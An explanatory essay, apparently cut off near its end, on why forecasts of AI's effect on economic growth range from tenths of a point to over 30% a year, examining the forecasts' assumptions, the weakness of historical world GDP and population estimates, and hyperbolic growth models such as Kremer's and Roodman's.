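# Uncertainty about AI growth forecasts: why economic history does not settle the disagreement

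## The forecasts and how far apart they are

Economists usually measure economic growth as the yearly increase in gross domestic product (GDP), the inflation-adjusted value of the final goods and services a country produces. US GDP has grown by about 3% a year on average since 1947, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, economists, banks and AI researchers have published forecasts of how much artificial intelligence (AI) will change that rate, and the forecasts differ unusually widely. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports a range of 0.1% to 30% additional growth a year over the coming decade.

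Four estimates show the spread. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024), expects AI to add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to US productivity growth. Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at the bank Goldman Sachs put the gain at just under 1.5 points in *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (2023). Korinek and Suh, in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), simulated an economy that ends up growing by 18% a year once machines can do all human work. The research institute Epoch AI simulated the world economy in *GATE* (2025), and its results include growth rates well above 30%.

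"Productivity" can mean either of two measures. Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital, and economists use it to separate the contribution of technology from that of extra workers and machines. Gross world product (GWP) is GDP for the whole world. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the work people do, though authors differ on whether this includes physical work. Korinek and Suh, for example, refer to all human tasks in their abstract but to all cognitive tasks in their introduction.

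The table also includes two institutional estimates as reported in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). One is from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, and the other is from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Goldman Sachs has two rows because it has published a GDP forecast as well as its better-known productivity estimate.

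| Source | Quantity | Size | Place | Period | Conditional on AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | TFP | At most 0.66% in total, about 0.064 points a year | US | Ten years | No |
| Penn Wharton, in Karger and colleagues | Level of productivity and GDP | 1.5% higher, later 3.7% higher | US | By 2035 and by 2075 | No |
| OECD, in Karger and colleagues | Labour productivity growth | 0.4 to 1.3 points a year | Countries with high exposure to AI | Ten years | No |
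| Hatzius and colleagues (Goldman Sachs) | Labour productivity growth | Just under 1.5 points a year | US | Ten years after widespread adoption | No, but conditional on adoption |
| Goldman Sachs, GDP forecast | GDP growth | 0.1 points, rising to 0.4 | US | 2027 and 2034 | No |
| Korinek and Suh | Total growth of output | 18% a year | A model economy resembling an advanced country | After full automation, which takes 20 years | Yes |
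| Epoch AI | Total growth of GWP | 2 to 20 times the recent 3% a year | World | While automation proceeds, roughly a decade | In effect yes: every task becomes automatable |

Some of these figures differ from the commonly cited ones. The 0.07 points a year that commentators attribute to Acemoglu comes from an earlier draft. A 2024 Marginal Revolution blog post, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, quotes part of that draft's abstract, which gives a ceiling of 0.71% over ten years. The published article lowers the ceiling to 0.66%, and to 0.53% after allowing for tasks that are hard for AI to learn.

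Epoch AI's result, taken literally, is a range of about 6% to 60% growth a year. The single figure of 30% probably comes partly from its use as the customary threshold for very fast growth, and partly from commentary such as *On Not Feeling the AGI*, which describes the model's default result as roughly 30% of additional growth a year.

### Levels, rates and kinds of output

A technology can make an economy larger once, which economists call a level effect, or make it grow faster indefinitely, which they call a growth effect. Suppose an economy would otherwise grow by 2% a year. A level effect of 7% leaves it 7% larger than it would have been, both after ten years and after fifty. A growth effect of 1.5 percentage points leaves it 16% larger after ten years and more than twice as large after fifty. A boost of 1.5 points that lasts only ten years, which is what Goldman Sachs described, amounts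 to a level effect spread over a decade.

Published summaries often mix levels with growth rates. Goldman Sachs' *Generative AI could raise global GDP by 7 percent* gives a level (7% of world GDP) and a rate (1.5 points of productivity growth over ten years) in the same sentence. AI Frontiers compares Acemoglu's 0.71% with Korinek and Suh's 18% and describes the difference as 25-fold. But 0.71% is a ten-year total and 18% is a rate for one year, so the yearly ratio is about 250. Even that ratio compares different quantities, because Acemoglu's number is only the growth added by AI, while the 18% is total growth, including the roughly 2% in Korinek and Suh's model without AGI.

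The choice between TFP and GDP matters less, though it can still double a forecast. When technology makes capital more productive, firms buy more of it, and the extra capital raises GDP beyond the gain in TFP. Acemoglu converts his 0.66% TFP gain into a GDP gain of 0.93% to 1.16% over ten years, or up to 1.56% if firms invest as heavily as they did in earlier automation technologies. He adds that the extra GDP is no extra gain in welfare, because households consume less to fund the investment. A reader who sees "0.064 points a year" for TFP in one newspaper and "about 1.5% over the decade" for GDP in another could easily take them for rival forecasts, though both come from the same paper.

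The forecasts also differ in the places and technologies they cover. GWP grows partly because the population grows and poorer countries catch up with richer ones, and US figures per worker leave out both effects. AI Frontiers drew its comparison chart by applying growth rates for the world and for a group of 47 countries to US GDP. McKinsey's range of 1.5 to 3.4 percentage points a year, which Acemoglu cites as an example of high expectations, covers other automation technologies as well as AI.

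### Forecasts and scenarios

Acemoglu's estimate is a forecast, which he thinks describes the next ten years or at least bounds them. Korinek and Suh instead simulate four scenarios to illustrate their theory. In the "business-as-usual" scenario, output grows by about 2% a year. In the two AGI scenarios, full automation arrives within 20 years or within five, dates they took from a remark by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. The 18% is the steady growth rate that the economy reaches after full automation, and it follows from four assumed parameters: (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.10) / 2 = 0.18, where 0.5 is the productivity of capital, 0.04 the rate at which people discount the future, 0.10 the rate at which capital wears out, and 2 a measure of how strongly people prefer smooth consumption. A different productivity parameter would give a different rate. For the decade ahead, Acemoglu reads the baseline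 AGI scenario as implying that GDP doubles, which is an average of about 7% a year, not 18%. He writes that Korinek and Suh "predict" this, although they present the scenario as an illustration.

Epoch AI is more explicit about how uncertain its numbers are. In the default run of its model, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho (2025), who present the model, call that outcome extremely unlikely in *AI and explosive growth redux*. The same run has the world investing $25 trillion in AI in 2025, compared with the $500 billion commitment of OpenAI's Stargate project. In the model's documentation, Epoch AI describes the quantitative predictions as "substantially more uncertain and unreliable" than the broad patterns. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), leaves out all productivity growth that does not come from AI, which lowers the results, so the errors may not all be on the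 high side.

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) gave about even odds that widespread automation and then explosive growth will both happen by 2100. Karger and colleagues report this as a conditional forecast, with roughly 50% odds of explosive growth if AI capable of broadly replacing human labour arrives. On that reading, the overall chance would be below 50%, because such AI might not arrive.

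### Growth rates and doubling times

A growth rate is easiest to grasp as the time output takes to double. At a constant annual rate g, that takes ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. At 2.5% a year, the median forecast for US growth in the survey by Karger and colleagues, output doubles in 28 years. At 18% it doubles in a little over four years, and at 30% in 2.6 years. After a decade, an economy growing by 30% a year would be nearly 14 times its original size, whereas one growing by 2.5% would be 28% larger.

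The small forecasts also imply very different doubling times. If all of Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points passed into annual GDP growth and stayed there, an economy growing by 2% a year would double in just under 34 years instead of 35. Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points, if they lasted, would cut the time to about 20 years. People would notice the added prosperity in the Goldman Sachs case, though economists would disagree about its causes. In the Acemoglu case, the extra growth might be too small for statisticians to detect.

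Growth is superexponential, or hyperbolic, when the percentage growth rate rises as the economy gets larger, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the growth rate doubled every time output doubled, an economy starting at 2% growth would take about 35 years to double, 18 to double again and nine to double a third time.

Most of this literature defines explosive growth as GWP growth above 30% a year. The threshold comes from *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy that examined whether the world might cross it by 2100. It is a round number, about ten times the present rate, and has no special significance in theory. Growth can be explosive by this definition while holding steady, and an economy could accelerate for centuries without coming near 30%. Korinek and Suh's 18% falls short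 of the threshold. In Epoch AI's default run, growth passes it only when AI can do about 50% to 70% of all tasks, although Potlogea and Ho find that growth above 20% is possible when AI can do as little as 30% of tasks.

### Three questions in one number

Karger and colleagues point out that any forecast of AI's economic effects combines a forecast of what AI systems will be able to do with a forecast of how the technology will spread through the economy. A growth forecast involves three questions: how capable AI becomes, how fast people and firms adopt it, and how adoption affects output. Two forecasters can give opposite answers to all three and still reach the same final number, or disagree about only one and end up far apart.

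Acemoglu assumes that 20% of US labour tasks are exposed to AI and that AI can profitably do 23% of those within ten years. Multiplying these shares by an average cost saving of 14.4% gives his figure of 0.66%.

Goldman Sachs's two rows in the table differ mainly in what they assume about adoption. The 1.5 points describe ten years in which AI is already in wide use. The bank's October 2023 GDP forecast added only 0.1 points to US growth in 2027 and 0.4 points in 2034, about a quarter of the 1.5. That brought total growth in 2034 to 2.3% (Advisor Perspectives, *Goldman Lifts US, Global Long-Term Growth Forecasts on AI Boost*, 2023). Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* gives three reasons for the smaller figures. Businesses will take years to adopt the technology. Existing forecasts already assume a good deal of innovation, so adding the full effect of AI would count some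 of it twice. Productivity growth from other sources has also been slowing.

Korinek and Suh treat AI capability as an assumption, setting the date of full automation in advance for each scenario. Epoch AI's model makes capability depend on computing power and assumes that enough computing power will eventually automate any task. The model leaves out the slow spread of new technology through firms, an omission critics raised and Potlogea and Ho acknowledge.

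O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, attribute the wide range of estimates largely to different assumptions about AI capability. They say that AI researchers expect AGI and most economists do not, and that the low estimates are based only on recent models such as GPT-4. The table is consistent with this, because every estimate below two percentage points excludes AGI and every estimate above that assumes something close to it. But capability cannot be the whole explanation, because Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree more about the effects of highly capable AI than about how soon it will come.

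### Why forecasters turn to history

No economy has yet run on machines that do all human work, so there is no direct evidence of how fast one would grow. Forecasters at both ends of the range rely instead on the record of earlier technologies and earlier changes in the rate of growth. Goldman Sachs's economists used that record to justify caution. The electric motor and the personal computer raised productivity more than a decade after their invention, and the gains appeared in national statistics only when about half of the affected businesses had adopted them. The bank also notes that growth in total factor productivity (TFP) tends to slow as countries develop, except in rare "regime shifts" such as the first and second industrial revolutions. Forecasters of very fast growth have another such shift in mind.

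Davidson compares two trends that lead to different forecasts. In the countries with the most advanced technology, GDP per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, with no sign of speeding up. Over the last 10,000 years, annual growth in world output has risen from a few hundredths of a percent to a few percent. Extending the 150-year trend gives growth of around 2% per person in 2100, while extending the 10,000-year trend gives explosive growth within a few decades. Both trends are real, and the steady period is also the latest part of the long acceleration, so a forecaster who extends one trend can't dismiss the data behind the other. Davidson gives some weight to each. He gives more to the steady trend for the near future, partly because its data are better, and more to the accelerating trend for the distant future.

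## How the long-run record of economic growth is built

The 10,000-year trend depends on figures for world output in centuries when nobody measured it. Economists produce them by multiplying an estimate of world population by an estimate of income per person, and for most of the period both estimates are close to guesswork. Bradford De Long's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998) explains its method unusually clearly, and forecasters have used its series since. For example, AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* uses De Long's series to argue that growth rates have risen with the size of the world economy.

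### A figure for 5000 BCE

De Long began with a world population of 5 million, taken from a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer. To estimate income per person, he used world income figures going back to 1820, published by Angus Maddison, a British economist who spent his career estimating historical GDP. De Long noticed that until about the Second World War, population grew faster when income was higher. Each extra percentage point of yearly population growth went with an extra $1,165 of income per person, in 1990 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries.

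He assumed that the same relationship held in prehistory, when a population could grow only if people produced more than they needed to survive. This implies an income of about $340 per person per year when the population hardly grows. In Kremer's estimates, the population was growing slightly faster than that around 5000 BCE, so income per person comes out at $381. Multiplying by 5 million people gives a GWP of $1.91 billion.

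De Long's preferred figure for the same year is only $0.51 billion. He estimated that three-quarters of present-day spending goes on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800, so he multiplied growth since 1800 by four, a step he called somewhat arbitrary. Because he measured everything in 1990 dollars, the extra growth after 1800 lowers his estimates of all earlier incomes. Another version, which keeps this adjustment but follows Maddison in holding income constant before 1500, gives $0.57 billion.

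The fourfold adjustment does not change growth rates before 1800, because it shrinks every earlier figure in the same proportion. It does make the modern acceleration larger. Between 1800 and 2000, GWP grew by about 2.1% a year without the adjustment and 2.8% with it.

### Where the population figures come from

Kremer took most of his population figures from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), according to *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?* (Newberry 2023). McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for general readers. In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (2021), the Yale economist Timothy Guinnane worked out how McEvedy and Jones arrived at their numbers.

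McEvedy and Jones started from a country's first census where they could, and worked backwards. This can be accurate if enough records of births and deaths survive, as they do for England back to 1541. Few other countries have such records, and most held no census before the nineteenth century. For Burma, they had a count of houses from 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871, yet they gave population figures back to 400 BCE. They gave Afghanistan half the population of Iran at every date before 1900. For about a third of all countries, they assumed the same growth between the years 1 and 1000. Elsewhere they estimated how many people a region's economy could have supported. Newberry notes that for the period before 10,000 BCE, they reasoned partly from the density of present-day gorilla populations.

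McEvedy and Jones were frank about all this. "We haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky," they wrote. "Well, not often." They defended their world population estimate for the year 1 partly by saying that it fitted an exponential curve, which they thought everyone accepted as the best description of human population growth. A researcher who fits a curve to their figures may therefore just recover the one they had in mind.

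Later compilations have not solved the problem. Newberry compared six population datasets and found that few, if any, were independent of the others. Newberry considers HYDE, a database of past population and land use, the best of them, but its figures for the period before the mid-twentieth century are nearly identical to those of McEvedy and Jones, who relied on estimates from the 1940s. Newberry could not trace the sources of the early figures published by the United Nations or the Population Reference Bureau, a research centre. De Long had already noted that the published estimates were very close together, and warned that this did not make them correct.

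HYDE gives the uncertainty of its totals as 5% in 1900, 25% in 1700, 75% in the year 1 and 95% in 10,000 BCE. These ranges are based partly on its compilers' judgement, and HYDE also includes a second set twice as wide.

### The assumed income

Maddison later extended his series back to the year 1. His population figures for dates before 1500 draw heavily on McEvedy and Jones, though Guinnane finds that he revised 23% of their country figures for the year 1000. For income, he assumed that people in any sufficiently primitive society lived on about $400 a year, which he regarded as subsistence.

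In *A. Maddison*, a review of Maddison's *Contours of the World Economy*, the economic historian Gregory Clark calls the figures before 1820 "fictions". Of Maddison's 27 income estimates for the year 1000, 26 lie between $400 and $450. Clark calculates that $400 would have bought about 0.75 kg of bread a day, or 1,500 calories, with nothing left for clothing or shelter. Surviving groups of hunter-gatherers and shifting cultivators eat more than that, a median of 2,340 calories a day. In an economy at Maddison's subsistence level, an unskilled worker would earn the equivalent of about 1.5 kg of bread a day, but English farm labourers in the 1440s earned 9 kg. Clark also points out that Maddison gave Austria, Denmark, Finland, Sweden and Switzerland the same growth in income per person, 0.170% a year, for more than three centuries.

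Clark writes that Maddison's series would show no growth in income between 1 and 1820 if Maddison had set subsistence at $700 instead of $400. Spread over 18 centuries, the difference amounts to about 0.03 percentage points of growth a year, which is tiny by modern standards. But the population in Kremer's data grew by only about 0.09% a year over roughly the same period, so the choice of subsistence level changes the growth rate of total output by about a third.

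Maddison has defenders. Persson (2008), in *The Malthus delusion*, accused Clark of dismissing painstaking work because it conflicted with his Malthusian theory, in which population growth absorbs any gain in output and income per person stays near a fixed level. But Persson was responding to an earlier book by Clark, and the evidence on wages and diet in the review does not depend on that theory. Others argue that putting numbers on the past forces historians to state their assumptions. Maddison's figures for Britain are a good example, since new estimates by Stephen Broadberry and colleagues replaced them after Clark's criticism.

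There is much less evidence for most of the ancient world. According to Asterisk's *GDP We Really Don't Know How Good We Have It*, the Maddison Project, which continues Maddison's work, took all its income estimates for the year 1 from a single 2009 paper on the Roman Empire by Walter Scheidel and Steven Friesen. Scheidel and Friesen had only one wheat price for Roman Egypt from the mid-first to the mid-second century. They estimated that people consumed the equivalent of 680 kg of wheat a year. Valuing a subsistence ration of 390 kg at Maddison's $400 turns this into $700, or $1,116 in 2011 dollars, the Project's figure for Egypt. The figure therefore depends on the same disputed $400, although it looks like a separate estimate.

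Governments began to compile GDP only around the 1930s. Historians later reconstructed the figures for the preceding century from records that are better than those for earlier periods but still have many gaps.

### Population counted twice

Because assumed incomes vary so little, GWP before 1800 is close to population multiplied by a constant. Between 10,000 BCE and 1800, population in De Long's table rises 225-fold, while income without the fourfold adjustment roughly doubles. De Long calculated income from the rate of population growth, so the doubling is not separate evidence of growth. Whenever population growth speeds up in Kremer's figures, De Long's method also raises income, which makes GWP appear to accelerate more than population. The method also produces odd results, such as an average person who is slightly richer in 800 BCE than in 1600.

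Some evidence supports the idea that early technology made populations larger rather than richer. The economists Ashraf and Galor found that between 1 and 1500, places with better technology and more productive land had denser populations but not significantly higher living standards. If so, population is a reasonable stand-in for total output. But Guinnane criticises Ashraf and Galor, among other economists, for relying on McEvedy and Jones. Since McEvedy and Jones sometimes inferred a region's population from their impression of its economy, a correlation between the two may partly reflect how they made their estimates.

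### How many observations there are

De Long's table lists 38 dates up to 1800, 11 of which fall between 10,000 BCE and 400 BCE. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) writes that, as far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for that whole period come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Treating the 11 dates as separate measurements in a statistical test will make the result look far more certain than one paragraph can support.

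Country figures have the same weakness. McEvedy and Jones divided Africa into only 12 regions, and economists who wanted national figures split each region's total among modern countries. This gives every country in a region the same growth rate, and Guinnane calls these countries clones. He reran a well-known study by Nathan Nunn and Nancy Qian, which had found that the introduction of the potato increased population in the Old World. Once he removed the African clones, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

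Gaps between dates also hide the timing of changes. Maddison's table *World GDP, 20 Countries and Regional Totals, 0–1998 A.D* has only five dates before 1820: 0, 1000, 1500, 1600 and 1700. It would look the same whether growth jumped within a single generation in the twelfth century or rose gradually from 1000 to 1500. Rounding adds more uncertainty. McEvedy and Jones have Portugal's population growing by 39% in the fifteenth century, but Guinnane shows that their rounded figures are consistent with growth of anywhere from about 20% to about 60%.

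Assumptions and gaps in the data can also create a sudden shift where there may have been none. In De Long's version with constant early incomes, income stays flat for thousands of years and then grows by 0.2% a year from 1500, because the assumption ends there. Newberry added up the Maddison Project's regions to get a world total and found a sharp rise around 1250 followed by a long decline, probably because the set of regions with data changed.

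Much can depend on a single population estimate, such as the one for 5000 BCE. De Long mentions a 1986 estimate by Blaxter of roughly 40 million people, about eight times the other estimates of around 5 million. The table combines each estimate with Kremer's figures of 4 million for 10,000 BCE and 170 million for the year 1.

| Population in 5000 BCE | Yearly growth, 10,000 to 5000 BCE | Yearly growth, 5000 BCE to 1 CE |
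|---|---|---|
| 5 million (Kremer) | 0.004% | 0.07% |
| 40 million (Blaxter) | 0.046% | 0.029% |

Population growth becomes about 16 times faster in the second half of the period with Kremer's number, but slows down with Blaxter's. Blaxter is alone among the authors De Long compared and may well be wrong, but the others' agreement is weak evidence because they borrowed from one another.

### Radiocarbon evidence

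Archaeologists can estimate early populations without relying on McEvedy and Jones. Larger populations leave more charcoal, bone and other organic remains, and radiocarbon dating gives the age of each sample. Archaeologists count the samples from each century to get a rough curve of a region's population.

Garfinkel examined several such datasets, which he believed economists had not analysed before. They often show isolated bursts of rapid growth, which the archaeologists usually attribute to the start of intensive farming in the region. Garfinkel concluded that the best-grounded data conflicted at least weakly with the idea that the growth rate had risen in proportion to the size of the economy since farming began. The data fit more easily with growth that came in episodes at different times in different places.

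The radiocarbon method also has serious problems. Older remains have had longer to decay, so early populations can look too small and growth too fast. In an exchange below Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that the number of remains also depends on how people live and what they make. If so, the method is least reliable when a society takes up farming, which is the change it is supposed to measure. Garfinkel put the chance that the radiocarbon data are useless for deciding between gradual and sudden acceleration at about one in three. He also did not know whether archaeologists date the start of intensive farming independently of the population curve or place it where the curve begins to rise.

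Newberry considers both the archaeological record and genetic evidence too patchy to support estimates for the whole world, but accepts a 2011 genetic study by Gignoux, Henn and Mountain as support for a sharp rise in population when farming began. The study found that population grew five times as fast with agriculture as it had in earlier expansions of hunter-gatherers.

### What survives the errors

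Christiano accepted most of Garfinkel's criticism of the data but argued that growth must have sped up at some point before 1700. World output grew about fivefold between the years 1 and 1700. If it had grown at the same rate for the previous 10,000 years, it would have increased 13,000-fold by the year 1. With incomes near subsistence, that would mean only about 15,000 people were alive in 10,000 BCE. Kremer's estimate is 4 million, and nobody thinks the estimates are wrong by that much.

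Christiano acknowledged that the argument is weaker than it first appears. If the figure for the year 1 is too low and output only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation requires just a 100-fold increase over the previous 10,000 years, which is quite plausible. In Kremer's data, population grew by 0.037% a year before the year 1 and 0.061% a year from then until 1500. Raising his figure for the year 1 by half, which is well within HYDE's margin of error, changes those rates to 0.042% and 0.034%, so growth no longer accelerates.

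No plausible correction removes the modern acceleration. In De Long's series without the fourfold adjustment, GWP grew by about 0.05% a year from 10,000 BCE to 1700 and by about 1.6% a year from 1700 to 2000. If his figure for 10,000 BCE were ten times too high and his figure for 1700 were half what it should be, both errors would exaggerate the acceleration, but growth would still have risen from 0.07% to 1.3% a year, an 18-fold increase. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, written in defence of the view that growth could explode this century, treats the much faster growth of the industrial era as undisputed and how it came about as an open question. Garfinkel agrees that growth rose greatly around the Industrial Revolution. He is also fairly sure that it was much faster between 1500 and 1800 than in the three centuries before, though he considers the exact shape of the rise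 uncertain even in that period.

The dispute is over whether growth sped up gradually over thousands of years, or stayed roughly constant for long periods and jumped when people took up farming and again when they industrialised. The early figures cannot settle this, because researchers filled in most of the years between them using assumptions about how populations grow.

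## Fitting one accelerating curve to the whole record

If growth sped up gradually over thousands of years, one equation might describe the whole record. The usual candidate makes the growth rate depend on the size of the economy:

g = s · y^B

Here g is the yearly growth rate, y is the size of the economy, s is a constant that sets the pace, and B measures how strongly growth responds to size. The growth rate is constant when B is 0, which gives exponential growth, and doubles whenever output doubles when B is 1. Values in between give a weaker acceleration. With B = 0.55, a doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46, so an economy growing by 3% a year would be growing by 4.4% once it had doubled. A negative B would mean that growth slows as the economy gets larger.

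### The date of infinite output

For any B above zero, output reaches infinity at a definite date. The growth rate rises by B% for every 1% that output grows, and output grows at the rate g, so the growth rate increases by B · g² a year. Its reciprocal, 1/g, therefore falls by exactly B each year. Growth becomes infinite when 1/g reaches zero, and the number of years this takes is

T = 1 / (B · g)

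At today's growth rate of about 3%, 1/g is 33.3. If B is 0.55, 1/g falls by 0.55 a year and reaches zero after about 61 years.

| B | Growth rate after output doubles | Years until growth reaches 30% | Years until output is infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.2% | 300 | 333 |
| 0.55 | 4.4% | 55 | 61 |
| 1 | 6% | 30 | 33 |

With B = 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into 33 years. Whatever the value of B, growth passes 30%, the threshold for explosive growth, when nine-tenths of the time until the curve reaches infinity has passed.

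No economy can produce an infinite amount, so economists take the infinity as a sign that the equation must stop holding before that date. The most thorough attempt to fit the equation to history is *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, by Open Philanthropy researcher Roodman (2020). It lists three things the equation leaves out. Discoveries take time to spread, whereas the equation treats growth as continuous tiny improvements that reach everyone at once. People also change how much they consume and invest when their circumstances change, and production uses up energy and materials. In one of Roodman's simulations, a growing economy runs down its natural resources, and output shoots up as before, then collapses towards zero. A model can therefore reproduce the long acceleration without ending in infinity.

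The equation does not show where it stops holding. It might break down when growth reaches 300% a year, or it might have broken down already. With B = 0.55, the curve reaches 30% annual growth only about six years before output becomes infinite, so a forecaster who rejects the date for infinite output needs a separate reason to believe the date for 30% growth.

### Population and ideas

In a 1960 paper in *Science*, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot used the equation with world population as y. They pointed out that exponential growth does not require people to affect one another. Two separate populations that each grow by 1% a year also grow by 1% when counted together. Real people compete for land and food, which slows growth, and copy one another's inventions, which speeds it up. Both effects depend on how many people there are. Von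 Foerster and his colleagues fitted the curve to 2,000 years of population estimates and found that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, takes the choice of a Friday the 13th as a sign that the prediction was a joke. The curve was still a serious description of the data up to 1960, but it failed almost immediately afterwards. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. With B = 1, population would have had to be growing by about 15% a year in 2020 to reach infinity on the predicted date.

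In a 1993 paper, the source of many of the early population figures, Michael Kremer explained why such a curve might arise. More people have more ideas, ideas raise output, and extra output feeds more people. If everyone has the same chance of making a useful discovery, twice as many people improve technology twice as fast. While incomes stay near subsistence, population keeps pace with technology, so it also grows twice as fast, which is the equation with B = 1.

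The mechanism works because any number of people can use the same idea at once. Roodman illustrates this with an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, investment doubles all four. Doubling the labour, capital and skills is like building a second copy of the economy, so it doubles output. Doubling technology makes both copies twice as productive, which brings output to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so each input grows by 4 units instead of 1, from 2 to 6. Output rises ninefold, to 36. If technology had stayed at 1, output would only have doubled in each generation.

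Kremer tested the theory by estimating how population growth between two dates depended on the population at the first date. With data from one million BCE to 1960, he found B = 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11, and another regression gave 1.03. Both are reasonably close to 1, the value implied by the simple version of his theory. But the data in the first regression end just before population growth began to slow, so they could not have shown that von Foerster's curve would fail.

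He also had evidence that does not depend on the shape of any curve. Five regions of the world had no contact with one another for thousands of years, and their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. Five regions can be ranked in 120 ways, so a perfect match by chance is unlikely. Davidson counts this in favour of the theory, but notes that Eurasia also seems to have had better plants and animals for farming than Australia. This advantage could have produced some of the same ranking, and five regions are too few to separate the explanations.

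### Adding chance to the equation

Kremer's statistical method assumes that growth follows the curve over each interval and that a random error is added at the end. But historical shocks happen during the intervals, and their effects build up. A plague that reduces output also reduces later growth, because growth depends on output, and an early invention raises both. The method is also inconsistent across interval lengths, because applying it to two consecutive five-year intervals gives a different spread of outcomes than applying it once to the full ten years. This matters for a series whose first two dates are 5,000 years apart and whose last two are nine years apart.

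Roodman therefore put the shocks into the growth process itself:

dY = (s · Y^(1+B) + δ · Y) dt + σ · √(Y · Y^(1+B)) dW

The first term is the earlier equation, multiplied by Y to give the change in output instead of its growth rate. The second allows for steady decay, such as forgotten knowledge, and turns out to be tiny. In the third, dW is a fresh random shock at every instant and σ sets the typical size of the shocks. Roodman chose the rule for how shocks grow with the economy because it makes the mathematics manageable. The rule has no basis in history, and he warns that it may misstate how random history has been.

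With that rule, Y^(−B), which is proportional to 1/g and reaches zero when output becomes infinite, follows a random process that mathematicians solved in the 1950s. The solution gives the exact probability of moving from any level of output to any other over an interval of any length. Roodman could then search for the values of s, B, δ and σ that make the historical record most probable. When he tried both methods on simulated histories with a known B, his estimates of B had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.14 for Kremer's method.

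His data run from $1.6 billion of world output in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. The early data rely on the same doubtful population and income figures as other long-run series, so he gave the oldest observations a third as much weight as the newest. His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. In half of the fitted model's simulations from 2019, output becomes infinite by 2047, and the 95% range extends 16 years either side of that date. His other choices of data move the date by up to a quarter of a century.

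| Data used by Roodman | B | Median year of infinite output |
|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| From 10,000 BCE, yearly figures after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| From 1,000,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 1,000,000 BCE, yearly figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |

Davidson used the same model to estimate the first year in which growth exceeds 30%. The median is 2043, with an 80% range of 2034 to 2065. That median is the source of the claim of even odds of explosive growth by 2043. Roodman's June 2020 paper uses data only up to 2019, so neither forecast accounts for growth since then.

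Roodman had hoped that adding chance would make the explosion possible but not inevitable. Chance makes his simulated histories vary widely. One takes off by 3000 BCE, and others have not taken off by 5000 CE. But when the model starts from the economy of 2019, the probability that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69. The probability is this extreme only because the calculation assumes that the equation is right. As Roodman points out, his ranges cover random events and imprecise parameter estimates, but not the chance that the model has the wrong structure.

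### Why 2047 comes so soon

At 3% growth and B = 0.55, the formula for T gives 61 years, or 2080 counting from 2019. The median in Roodman's model is 2047, 33 years earlier, because the model uses today's growth rate from the fitted curve instead of the measured rate. With his estimates and 2019 output, g = s · y^B gives growth of about 7% a year, but actual growth in 2019 was 2.9%. At 7%, T is about 25 years, and the random shocks account for the few years between that result and the median. Anyone who accepts Roodman's B but starts from the actual growth rate would expect 30% growth in the 2070s.

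The predicted date has also moved as new data have come in. When Roodman used only data up to 2000, the median year of infinite output was 2031. Adding 19 more years of data made it 16 years later, 2047. With De Long's series, which also ends in 2000, the median was 2022.

Errors in the ancient data make less difference. Roodman multiplied every figure by a factor that reaches 2.7 for the oldest dates and shrinks almost to 1 for the newest, then repeated the test dividing by the same factors. The median stayed between 2043 and 2050. But these tests raise or lower all the early figures together, so they don't show whether the timing of the early acceleration is real. He also tested his model against steady exponential growth, which he rejected decisively. However, hardly anyone believes that the economy has grown at a single rate since 10,000 BCE, and the test did not include a more plausible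 alternative, a few constant rates with sudden changes between them.

The value of B also depends on how hard it is to find new ideas. Roodman calculates that a B of 0.55 implies that a given amount of research spending improves technology by about the same amount however much people have already discovered. In 2020, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues used US data from 1930 to 2015 to show that ideas have become much harder to find. In Roodman's terms, their result corresponds to a B of about 0.15. Growth would still accelerate in theory, but starting from 3% it would take about 220 years to become infinite. A forecaster who trusts the recent research data more than the ancient population data could therefore accept the theory and still expect no dramatic change in growth this century.

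### Where actual growth left the curve

Most of the historical figures lie between the 40th and 60th percentiles of Roodman's simulated histories. This is only weak evidence of a close fit, because the simulated histories spread out so widely that a path can stay near the middle while growing too slowly for one century and too fast for the next. He therefore ran a stricter test, in which he fitted the model only to the data before a given date, simulated the interval up to that date many times, and compared the results with what happened.

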